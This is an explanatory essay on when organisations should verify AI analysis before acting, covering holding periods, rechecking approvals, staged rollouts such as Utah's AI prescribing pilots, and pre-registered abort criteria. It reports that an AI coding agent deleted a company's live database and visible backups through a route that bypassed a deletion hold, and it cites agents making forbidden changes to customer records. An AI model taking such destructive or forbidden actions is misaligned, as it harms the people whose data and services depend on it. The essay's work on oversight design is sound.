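For an organisation that would otherwise act at once, a check is worth having if its full cost is less than

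(1 − *p*) × *k* × *L*

where *p* is the probability that the analysis is right, *k* is the share of false analyses that the check catches and *L* is the loss from a mistake. The limit here is 60 for the perfect check and 48 for the imperfect one. The 60 is also the option value by the economists' formula. Someone who knew the truth before choosing would average 90, and someone who had to choose now would average 30.

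Whether it is worth waiting depends on the action as well as the analysis. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI agent that stored a shipping address 60 days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address for routine documents without checking it, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. The researchers prove that as a mistake becomes more harmful, the best policy can change from acting to checking, and then from checking to declining to act.

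The worked example shows the same pattern. With the imperfect check, the organisation should act at once if a mistake costs less than 125, and check first if it costs between 125 and 4,000. Above 4,000, it should turn the action down without paying for the check, because even the 2% chance that a false analysis passes the check outweighs the likely gain. A manager who asks for one more review when the stakes are very high may be in this range without realising it.

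Wang and colleagues also show that a check has no value if no possible result would change the decision. In their simulations, an agent that chose its checks by this standard spent 34% less on checking than one with a fixed policy and the same information, and its gate did not approve more harmful actions. If the head of purchasing intends to drop the foundry whatever its bank says, she has no reason to call the bank.

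### Ways to move the commitment point later

An organisation can change an action's commitment point. The simplest way is to add a *holding period*, during which people can cancel an action they have ordered. Railway, a company that hosts software and databases, had a 48-hour hold on deletions made through its website. In spring 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, by sending a command directly to Railway's servers. According to Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hold didn't apply to deletions ordered this way, so they couldn't be reversed.

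The command also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway at first indicated it couldn't recover the data but later restored it, apparently in full. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that the 48-hour hold now covers both routes. Other organisations could look for the same gap by listing every way to carry out an action, including old or rarely used ones.

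A hold has to last longer than it takes people to notice the error. Forty-eight hours is probably enough for a missing database, because customers complain within minutes. A 48-hour hold would not have saved the foundry, since nobody discovered the mistake until ten days after the contract was signed. A right to cancel within 14 days would have worked if somebody had used the time to phone the bank.

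*Provisional action* gives some of the benefit of acting without the full commitment. An employer who receives an AI report of fraud can suspend the employee on full pay while someone checks the accounts, and a newspaper can ask the accused for comment before it publishes. The manufacturer can pause one order, and reliance can also grow in stages this way. These steps still do some harm, since colleagues notice a suspension and even one missed order may hurt a small foundry.

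Saved copies make more actions reversible, but only if someone makes the copies beforehand and stores them where the same mistake can't affect them. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an action counts as recoverable from a copy only after the system has confirmed that the copy exists. If saving fails, the action goes back to its original, stricter class. The copy should include the evidence behind a decision as well as the data it changed. For example, an organisation that wants to reinstate a supplier needs to know which decisions relied on the false page.

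*Delayed settlement* separates agreeing to a payment from making it final. An insurer can approve a claim on Tuesday and pay it on Friday, and a buyer can leave the money with a third party until the goods arrive. An approval can go out of date, so the delay also gives the organisation time to check the facts again just before the payment becomes final.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without a senior colleague. It approves one for $4,800, but before the insurer pays, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but paying the claim now would break the rule. In the paper's underwriting example, a senior underwriter properly approves cover for a commercial building after reviewing three exceptions to the guidelines. An inspector then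 reports a fourth exception before the insurer commits to the policy.

Bhadane and colleagues propose a system that records every fact an approval relied on, cancels the permission to proceed when one of those facts changes, and checks again immediately before the action. They tested it on 42 scripted cases containing 23 actions that should not have gone ahead. A system that checked only once let 15 of these take effect, while the new one let through one, which became wrong after it had started. People had to review 14 of the 43 proposed actions with the new system, instead of five. Because Bhadane and colleagues wrote the cases themselves and compared their system with one that could not recheck anything, the test shows that the mechanism works as designed but not how much it would save a real insurer.

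*Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) has the same limitation and supports the same conclusion. It simulated 144 payment histories, in 123 of which the bank should have held the payment. A version that relied on earlier information released 23 of those 123 payments, while versions that checked the current state released none. The check also has to cover other payments, because two payments of 40 can each fit under a limit of 70 but together exceed it. It should also cover the recovery funds meant to pay for mistakes. Of 576 combinations of losses tested, the simulated bank accepted 69 that its recovery funds could not cover, because it counted them as one pool when some of the money was available only for certain losses.

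Rechecking catches facts that have changed, but not a claim that was false from the start. Nothing about the foundry changed between Monday and Friday, so its page would have passed. To catch that kind of error, the final check needs to use independent evidence and cover all of it.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports that in simulated airline and retail service, AI agents without gates made forbidden changes to customer records in 11.1% of conversations. Adding gates before the change did not reduce this rate significantly. In the conversations that Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because they were reading a summary that left out facts such as the status of the order and whether the customer had proved their identity. A gate that reads only a weekly summary of the AI page would have much the same weakness.

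Holds can pile up as well. Kurz and colleagues point out that a bank could prevent every invalid payment by holding all payments, but this would harm its customers. They recommend giving each hold an owner, a replacement for when the owner is away, a deadline for review and a deadline for telling the customer what is happening. If the review deadline passes, the case goes to someone more senior and the payment stays on hold, so it isn't released just because a busy reviewer ignored it.

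### When delay does the harm

All of this assumes that the organisation has time to wait, and often it doesn't. In war, a missile launcher may move or fire while an officer looks for a second source. Each hour's delay in treating sepsis is associated with higher mortality. In markets, true bad news loses its value within minutes. If the story about United's bankruptcy had been new, an investor who stopped to check its date could have sold at about a quarter of the earlier price.

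A human reviewer may also make worse decisions than the AI system. Santoro argues this about military AI in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. His example is soldiers who see a white van after hearing that one may be carrying explosives. He disputes the common claim that only a human can read the context. He argues that engineers can build the clues into a model if they are regular enough to guide a soldier, and that when a situation is too new for the model, a frightened soldier with a few seconds to decide is unlikely to do better. He concludes that commanders should decide in advance how to weigh missed threats against civilian deaths, and that people in the field should watch for signs that the whole system is failing instead of overriding single decisions.

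This objection is even stronger if the AI in the worked example is right 99% of the time. Acting at once is then worth 93, and the check that catches 80% of errors saves only 4.8, less than half of what it costs. Each sound analysis that the reviewer wrongly stops also loses a gain of 100, so a reviewer who stops more than about one in 20 of them does net harm, even if the review is free and instant. The intensive care doctors stopped 29% of the safe recommendations they saw. As AI systems improve, more decisions will reach this point, and an organisation that insists on reviewing them all will spend money on reviews that make its results worse.

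Whether the objection holds depends on the price limit. In the original example, the imperfect check is worth having if it costs less than 48 in total. The check itself costs 10, so the delay can cost up to 38. If waiting costs 5 an hour, the organisation has about seven and a half hours to finish checking. If waiting costs 5 a minute, it has about seven and a half minutes, so a check that takes an hour is not worth running. For a perfect check, the delay can cost up to 50.

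By this test, Santoro is right about the white van and the missile launcher, but his argument doesn't cover the school at Minab or the Chinese ship, where officials had time to check. Even with better AI, a check is still needed when a mistake could do enough harm. If the analysis is right 99% of the time and the possible loss is 6,000, the limit is again 48.

An organisation that can't wait may still be able to act in a way it can reverse. A doctor who suspects sepsis can start antibiotics before the test results arrive and stop them if the results are negative. An exchange can halt trading and resume it an hour later. In the example, reducing the loss from a mistake from 600 to 50 made acting at once better than waiting for a perfect check. A missile strike can't be reversed, so Santoro's advice to settle the trade-offs beforehand is sound there even for readers who want a human to approve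 each shot.

The calculation fails when its inputs are wrong, and the most important input, the reliability of the analysis, is usually a guess. If people believe an analysis is right 90% of the time but the true figure is 80%, acting at once is worth −40 instead of 30. An average can also hide the cases that matter, since a system may be right 99% of the time about listed companies and far less often about family foundries. The harm from delay may also rise suddenly instead of steadily, as when an hour's wait does a patient no harm until they collapse.

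Clustered errors are a separate problem because a firm that could absorb 100 mistakes over a year might not survive 100 in one morning. The formula also assumes that every loss can be expressed as a number and falls on the decision-maker. But the foundry's owners bear most of the harm from the false prediction, and people don't agree on what number to assign to a child's life.

Competition also makes the limit unstable, because how much a firm loses by waiting depends partly on how fast others move. If one trading firm stops checking its analysis to keep up with quick rivals, those rivals have more reason to stop checking too. Each firm's calculation may be correct, yet all of them may end up acting on analysis that none has had time to check.

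## How should reliance on AI analysis grow in stages?

A firm that can't check every AI analysis can still increase its reliance on the system in stages, which limits how many decisions depend on it before anyone knows how often it is wrong. Most published examples come from hospitals, and Utah is now using stages to decide how much prescribing an AI system may do on its own.

### Five stages

| Stage | What it can reveal | What the organisation should show before moving on |
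|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | Whether the system gets known cases right | It does better than the present method on cases it has never seen |
| Silent trial | Whether it works on live data, and how many warnings it produces | Its error rate, judged by later outcomes, is below a limit set beforehand |
| Advice on a few cases, with full review before anyone acts | What people do with the advice | Reviewers catch planted errors, and the system's own errors are rare and mild |
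| Wider use, with every case reviewed afterwards | What happens when nobody stops an error in time | There is no serious harm in a stated number of cases, and staff can undo the errors they find |
| Routine use, with a sample reviewed | Whether the system stays as good as it was | The sample keeps meeting the same limits; otherwise the system goes back a stage |

Each stage can expose errors that earlier ones miss. A silent trial can reveal a broken data feed, which a test on past cases can't, but it can't show what a busy manager does with a wrong warning.

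Medical researchers have proposed several versions of this sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) adds a randomised trial before routine use. This gives much better evidence of benefit, but few purchasing departments could run one. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) requires every transition to have acceptance criteria set in advance, named people in charge, a procedure for going back, and a record of unresolved risks. It also says that a successful silent trial doesn't by itself justify live use.

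### Before anyone relies on the system

Tests on past cases tend to overstate a system's accuracy. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, point out that a model may depend on data that appears in old records but wouldn't have been available at the time of prediction. In a test on last year's bankruptcies, the manufacturer's system might use accounts that a supplier filed months late. A language model may even have been trained on reports of the bankruptcy, so the firm should test it on suppliers that failed after its training.

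A silent trial removes both advantages, and a model's performance can drop sharply as a result. *The silent trial*, from 2022, describes a model that reads ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than guessing, but no child's treatment depended on it at that stage. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the affected side and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected for this, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent cases.

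Other models pass their silent trials. In a 2025 paper, Campanella and others tested EAGLE, which predicts from a microscope slide whether a lung tumour carries a particular mutation. It scored 0.87 on slides from outside hospitals and 0.89 in a silent trial. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, silently ran a model that predicts length of stay on 1,052 heart admissions over six months, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. The hospital scored the predictions each month, which would have shown a decline that a single average could hide.

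Campanella and colleagues cite a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. This sample probably overstates how often models pass, since teams whose models fail have little reason to write up the results. Evidence is thinnest for the newest systems. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 8,532 registered trials and found almost no evaluation of generative or semi-autonomous AI on new patients.

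*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* explains that how long a silent trial should last depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the system predicts. The manufacturer screens 5,000 suppliers a quarter, of which perhaps 25 are in trouble. If it has to wait six months to see which ones fail, a one-quarter trial takes nine months. If the system flags 20 of the 25, the true share it catches could still plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 93%, so a cautious firm would run the trial for longer.

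An office can also run a version that takes less work. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors in Singapore first made their decisions about patients awaiting surgery as usual. They could ask a chatbot the same question only afterwards, and record whether it agreed.

### The first live cases

Some problems appear only when people start using the system. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, introduced a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes during a visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians' feedback during an introductory period exposed weaknesses in the tool's alert thresholds and prompts that could have led to alert fatigue. Observers also found that slow computers were delaying the advice, which no earlier test had shown. In the main comparison,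 physicians who rated a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, ran the study with Penda.

Penda also kept the tool running silently for the clinicians who didn't have access, so it could see which warnings they would have received. This is worth copying, because acting on warnings removes some of the evidence of whether they were right. If the manufacturer drops every supplier the AI page flags, it can't learn which of them would have delivered. If it keeps buying from a few flagged suppliers, in amounts it can afford to lose, it can keep counting false warnings.

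### The two pilots in Utah

In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients scan their faces with a phone and answer questions about their health. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the stages of the Doctronic pilot. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes Nolla's stages and quotes the company.

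| | Renewals (Doctronic) | Acne (Nolla) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians review before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients, two physicians each |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Physicians review a sample | 5–10% a month | 10% a month, plus every side effect or escalated case |
| Pass mark | Measures named, no figures given | 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events |

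Nolla also needs the state's written approval to move to the next stage, and its first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. Its gates are better than Doctronic's because they have pass marks, without which a company can't fail, but they are still weaker than they look.

If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* warns that close agreement may only mean that people rely on the system too much, which is a concern here because the physicians see the AI's prescription first. The agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight, so five disagreements over the strength of a cream lower it as much as five missed allergies.

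The adverse-event condition has a different flaw. In the first stage, two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it, so a clean record shows that the AI and two physicians are safe together. To learn about the AI alone, somebody has to count the prescriptions the physicians stopped and judge what each one would have done to the patient.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the disputed ones, which raised the share that at least one physician found appropriate to 97%. But the physicians relied on information that the AI had gathered, so their review wasn't independent evidence. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, neither physician would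 have known about it. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently, and that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

Utah's status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that Doctronic rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious incident after about three months. The pilot has also changed. Slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* show the removal of one drug from the permitted list and the addition of an outside party to validate the company's data.

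Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, or about 9% of all requests, and Doctronic's co-chief executive said the company could tune it to approve more. That may well be right for patients, but the old agreement rate wouldn't apply to the tuned version, so Doctronic should run the stored cases through the new version and then return to full review for a while.

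The stages can also shrink. In Doctronic's second phase, the agreement requires physicians to check all of the next 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that they will check 10% of cases, which would be 100 patients.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest error rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is roughly

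*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* cases without a serious error, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and it is a shortcut for the calculation behind Tan's 299 cases. The upper limit is about 3% after 100 cases without a serious error, and 0.6% after 500. If reviewers found no serious errors in 1,000 cases during Doctronic's second phase, the limit would be about 0.3%, compared with 3% if they reviewed only 100.

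The rule assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, the limit doubles, and 500 apparently clean cases allow 1.2%.

Utah's stages are adequate for catching common errors but much weaker against rare ones. If 2% of the acne prescriptions were seriously wrong, there would be an 87% chance of at least one serious error in the first 100. If one prescription in 10,000 contained a grave error, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing one among 500 patients, and 100,000 later patients would suffer about ten. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a grave error.

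The final stage wouldn't make up for this. If a fault produced 20 wrong prescriptions in a month, a 10% sample would miss all of them about 12% of the time, and a 5% sample about 36% of the time. Nolla's extra review of every side effect helps only with harm that a patient notices and reports.

The acne pilot is still defensible because its safety doesn't depend mainly on the count. It covers only topical treatments, and patients with severe or complex acne go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). A wrong cream can do harm, but a patient can usually stop using it in time. The renewal pilot has less of this protection. Its list of about 190 drugs includes blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeats. If 1,250 patients were spread evenly over the list, there would be fewer than seven per drug, and even seven error-free renewals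 of one drug would be consistent with an error rate of up to 35%.

Planted cases can fill part of the gap. Suppose one patient in 1,000 takes a second medicine that makes a renewal dangerous. Physicians would have to review about 300,000 patients to find 300 such cases, but a pharmacist could write 300 in a few weeks. If the system handles all of them correctly, it probably misses fewer than 1% of such cases, so this mistake would reach fewer than one patient in 100,000. The method works only for dangers that somebody has thought of, and only if the invented cases resemble real ones. Utah received a report from outside testers who had attacked Doctronic's system in a similar way and found potential weaknesses, although the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

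### How good early results mislead

The first cases are often the easy ones. Patients who try a prescribing app are probably more comfortable with phones than most, and a purchasing department is likely to start with large suppliers that publish full accounts. Five hundred correct analyses of such suppliers are little evidence that the AI will analyze a family foundry correctly. Each new type of case should therefore begin at an earlier stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) usefully limits Nolla to the services in its proposal and requires every party to sign any change.

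Outcomes can also arrive too late to guide the next stage. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* describes an Amsterdam hospital that is silently running a model to estimate heart patients' risk of death or unplanned admission within two years. The hospital can't fully score today's predictions until those two years have passed. The faster use of a system grows, the smaller the share of decisions with known outcomes. If use grows by a factor *g* each month and outcomes take *d* months to arrive, the organisation knows the outcome of at most about 1 in *g*ᵈ of the decisions it has made. If use doubles every month and outcomes take six months, that is one in 64.

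The conditions in which a system is used can later change. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising false alarms. The system itself can also change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that suppliers release new versions of language models, and their customers rewrite prompts and replace documents.

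Finally, one model can make the same error in many cases at once. A hundred doctors who each misjudge one patient in 100 will mostly misjudge different kinds of patient, but a single model with the same average error rate may misjudge everyone who has a certain skin tone or phone model. The rule of three also doesn't hold for such errors, because it assumes independent cases. If all 500 patients used the app in the same autumn, their results can't be used to predict how a software change would affect all of them at once.

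### Zillow bought faster than it learned

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell them. It set its offers by using algorithms to forecast what each house would sell for several months later. Every sale tested a forecast, so the number of sales shows roughly how much evidence the company was collecting. Its quarterly reports for 2021 give these figures:

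| 2021 | Houses bought | Houses sold |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 1,856 | 1,965 |
| April–June | 3,805 | 2,086 |
| July–September | 9,680 | 3,032 |

In two quarters, Zillow's house purchases grew more than fivefold while its sales grew by about half. In November, the company announced it was closing the business. It had written down the value of its houses by $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

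A simple gate would have slowed this down. If Zillow had capped each quarter's purchases at twice the number of houses it sold the quarter before, it would have bought about 4,170 in the third quarter. If the write-down had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $130 million.

A limit on the number of purchases wouldn't have been enough, though, because prices had been rising so quickly that a badly wrong forecast could still produce a profit. A gate based on profit would have let the expansion continue, while one based on the size of the forecasting error, in either direction, might have stopped it months earlier. All 9,680 purchases also depended on where the same housing market would go that winter, so they weren't separate bets.

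Zillow's trouble also shows why a small live stage can reveal problems that a silent trial can't. Sellers are more likely to accept offers that are too high, so even if Zillow's forecasts were right on average across all houses, the ones it bought would tend to be those it had overvalued. This effect doesn't appear in a silent trial because nobody accepts or refuses an offer.

The forecasts may not have been the only problem. The Wall Street Journal reported that Zillow had also raised its offers to catch up with a rival. But that supports the case for a gate, because managers in a hurry to grow are unlikely to wait for evidence unless a rule makes them.

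### When the decision comes only once

Acquiring a competitor and closing a factory are one-off decisions, as was boarding the Chinese ship, so a manager cannot review the first few cases before relying on AI analysis for the rest. The organisation can still commit in stages, but each stage is a step in preparing for the decision.

An organization can begin by testing the system on similar decisions whose outcomes are known, and by asking it for predictions that can be checked soon. A firm considering an acquisition because an AI analysis forecasts five years of strong growth could ask the same system to predict the target's sales for the next two months, then wait for the figures. If the predictions are bad, the firm has a good reason to stop, though good ones don't prove that the five-year forecast is right. Meanwhile, the firm can take steps it can reverse, such as hiring lawyers or signing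 a letter of intent that lets it withdraw.

Finishing the legal work and getting the money ready shows only that the firm is able to go ahead, but people may feel that the case has grown stronger. Likewise, the aircraft flying near the Chinese ship gave no evidence of what it carried. The last gate therefore has to test the analysis itself, using independent evidence.

Suppose that an AI analysis is right with a probability of 90%. The firm asks an outside source, which confirms 80% of true claims and only 10% of false ones. If the source confirms the analysis, the probability that it is right rises to

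(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 98.6%

If the source doesn't confirm it, the probability falls to about 67%. Suppose the firm instead asks a second AI system to read the same documents. It confirms 95% of true claims, but also 90% of false ones, because the same documents mislead it. Its agreement raises the probability only from 90% to 90.5%. A board that wants to be 95% sure before it signs would still fall short after four more opinions like this, even if each added as much evidence as the first.

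For the boarding, the outside source might have been a port inspector's record or a photograph of the loading. Whoever plans the decision should name the source at the start and find out how long an answer takes, because that determines how late the organisation can ask and still have time to stop.

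## How are abort criteria written before the analysis arrives?

Naming an outside source in advance settles where the evidence will come from. The organisation also has to decide which answer would make it stop. It should do this before anyone acts, because people tend to read new evidence as support for what they have already done.

### Why the timing matters

Suppose the head of purchasing has stopped ordering from the foundry and then learns that its last batch arrived on time. She could take this as a sign that the foundry is healthy, or that it is clearing its stock before it closes. If asked a month earlier what an on-time delivery would mean, she would have said that it counted in the foundry's favour.

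This bias appears even when nothing is at stake. Park, Arazi and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, showed 30 people 12 discs in sequence and asked them to estimate the position of the source behind them. After the sixth disc, participants judged whether the source lay to the left or the right. Later discs influenced the final estimate more if they agreed with that judgement than if they contradicted it, although brain recordings showed that participants had registered both kinds precisely. The effect was weaker when participants received a hint that was right 75% of the time instead of judging for themselves. If the same is true in offices, reading an AI page will bias a manager less than approving it will, so it is still worth writing a criterion after she has read the page but before she signs anything.

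People also choose which evidence to look at. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, Kaanders, Sepulveda and colleagues (2022) asked participants which of two patches held more dots, then let them look again before a final choice. Participants looked longer at the patch they had already chosen, especially if they were confident, and the more their viewing favoured it, the less often they changed their minds. When the researchers fixed how long each patch stayed on the screen, uneven viewing no longer had this effect. An abort criterion can similarly fix which evidence people will examine and on what day. But judging dots is very different from judging a supplier contract, so a firm can't use these experiments to estimate how large the bias will be.

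The manufacturer can write a criterion before seeing the analysis because it knows that some of its AI pages will predict supplier bankruptcies. It can write one criterion for all such warnings and add the supplier's name later. If the system produces a kind of finding that nobody expected, the criterion can be written by a colleague who has been told the proposed action but not the reasoning behind it.

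### What pre-registration has changed in science

Scientists face the same temptation. A researcher who measures ten unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment has a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level, and can then present it as the point of the study. *Pre-registration* means recording the hypotheses and planned tests before seeing the data.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. The investigators in the 25 later trials had all declared their main outcome in a public registry beforehand, and only two of those trials reported a benefit. Registration may not be the whole cause of the drop, since companies may also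 have had fewer good drugs to test. But about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods, so tougher comparisons don't explain it. Twelve of the later trials also found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which the investigators might have presented as the main result if they could have chosen it afterwards.

Psychology shows a similar gap. Some journals now review a study's plan and decide whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) found that the first hypothesis was supported in 44% of 71 such papers, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary ones. In parapsychology, *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) found significant results in 16% of pre-registered studies and 46.6% of others. However, researchers who pre-register may differ from those who don't, and comparisons of more closely matched psychology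 studies have not always found the gap.

The most useful finding for an organisation comes from economics. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) checked 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals for signs that researchers had adjusted their analyses until the results became significant, such as too many results just past the cutoff. Registration alone made no detectable difference, because many entries were too vague to constrain anyone. Studies that had also registered a detailed plan showed fewer of these signs. An earlier version, *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2022), describes a complete plan as one that covers the outcomes, statistical models and data-cleaning rules.

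A manager who writes "we will reconsider if the situation changes" is like a scientist who registers a study without a plan. Even a detailed plan may have to change when something unexpected happens, but people should record the change and the reason for it before they see the next result. Scientists often skip this step. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* (Sandoval-Lentisco, 2025) found that most departures from the registered plans went undisclosed.

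### The parts of a usable criterion

A complete criterion has seven parts. The examples below fill them in for a sepsis alert, a warning that a supplier will go bankrupt, and a report that a ship is carrying weapons components. All the figures are invented.

| Part | Hospital alert | Supplier contract | Intelligence report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | Sepsis cases the alert flagged before a doctor ordered any related test or treatment | Months of running costs the foundry can cover from its cash | Whether any original document or intercept identifies the cargo |
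| Threshold | Fewer than 20 of the latest 50 cases | Six months or more | None does |
| Time window | Review on the first of each month | Within ten working days of the warning, and before any contract longer than three months | Before aircraft take off, and again two hours before boarding |
| Independent source | Patient charts, read by two doctors who can't see the alerts | Audited accounts and a call to the foundry's bank | The manifest and intercepts, read by an analyst who hasn't seen the chatbot's answer |
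| Who decides | Head of patient safety | Finance director | Senior intelligence officer from outside the reporting team |
| Action | Switch off the alerts within a day and keep the model running silently | Resume normal orders the same day and end talks with the competitor | Cancel the boarding and tell everyone who received the report that it is withdrawn |
| If data are missing | Count each unread chart as a missed case | Keep half the orders, buy one trial batch and sign nothing longer than three months | Do not board; keep following the ship |

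A hospital can test its threshold before using it. If the alert catches 60% of cases early, it will fall below a threshold of 20 out of 50 about once in 700 reviews. If it catches only 20%, as Epic's first model did at Michigan before doctors had acted, it will almost always fall below that threshold. A threshold of 28 would be a poor choice, because an alert that catches 60% would fall below it by chance in roughly a quarter of reviews.

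In these examples, the people who decide did not commission the analysis and have little to lose if it is wrong. They may still not follow the criterion, which is a separate problem.

The last row matters because people easily mistake a missing result for a good one. Counting unread charts as missed cases stops the project team from keeping the alert running by falling behind on its reviews. If the foundry's accounts are missing, it may be failing and hiding them, or it may be a small, healthy firm that hasn't had a recent audit, so it makes sense to keep both options open until the finance director finds out which.

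Staff should also save the data exactly as they were when they applied the criterion. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* describes a deployment of HeartSteps, an app that encourages people to walk. When recent step counts were late, the algorithm used estimates instead, but nobody logged the estimates and the real counts later overwrote them, so researchers couldn't reconstruct what data the algorithm had used for its decisions. A hospital that corrects its charts after a review could lose the evidence for its decision to stop in the same way.

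### Finding what to watch

Intelligence analysts use a *key assumptions check* to find out what a judgement depends on. In the version described in *A Tradecraft Primer*, a CIA manual, analysts review their current view, write down every premise behind it, challenge each one and keep only those that must be true for the view to hold. The manual's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, where an explicit check might have kept investigators from narrowing the suspect's profile too soon. Many people were looking for a white van, but the two killers were driving a blue saloon car.

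*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) turned the same idea into a planning method for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions behind a plan, concentrating on those whose failure would significantly change it, and work out which ones could fail within the period the plan covers. For each of those they choose *signposts*, events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption is weakening. They then decide how to protect the assumption and how to prepare in case it fails anyway. RAND's later book on the method, also called *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), adds that unwelcome surprises often come from assumptions that leaders had forgotten they were making.

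For the decision to replace the foundry, the list might begin like this:

| What must be true | How it could be false | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| The page describes this foundry | Another firm has a similar name | The company number in the court record doesn't match |
| The information is current | The system read an old article | No source is less than 90 days old |
| A bankruptcy would stop deliveries | Many firms keep trading through one | The foundry's lender agrees to fund production |
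| The competitor can make the housings | Its castings may leak | More than two of the first 100 fail a pressure test |

A *premortem* can reveal problems that such a list misses. The team imagines that it is next March and the decision was a disaster, and each person writes down why. One buyer might write that the foundry was sound until the manufacturer stopped ordering. This happened in the original example, and it is hard to find by checking the AI page because it results from the firm's own action. The early sign would be the foundry's bank saying that the lost orders had caused the foundry's cash shortage.

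Good signs are hard to choose. Dewar and colleagues want them to be unambiguous and difficult to fake, and expect ambiguity to be harder to avoid. In one of their examples, planners wanted to know whether the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. Neither one UN intervention nor seven in a row would settle it, so somebody had to judge how many would count. A bank balance is clearer, but a struggling foundry could make its cash look healthy by delaying paying its bills until after the audit date. Several months of balances would be harder to fake.

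A sign must also come early enough to act on. Dewar and colleagues compare how soon an assumption could fail, how much warning there would be and how long the response would take. If the manufacturer needs three months to approve a new supplier and a late delivery gives it only two weeks' warning, it should start approving a second supplier now and leave the contract unsigned.

The evidence that these methods work is thin. Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, found that agencies had adopted such techniques widely without systematically testing them. In their small sample, intelligence papers that used the techniques considered a broader range of outcomes, but this doesn't show that the papers were more accurate. In earlier experiments on related techniques, structured hypothesis testing improved accuracy in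 one experiment and had little effect in another, and appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already held. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and rely instead on whether planners find it useful.

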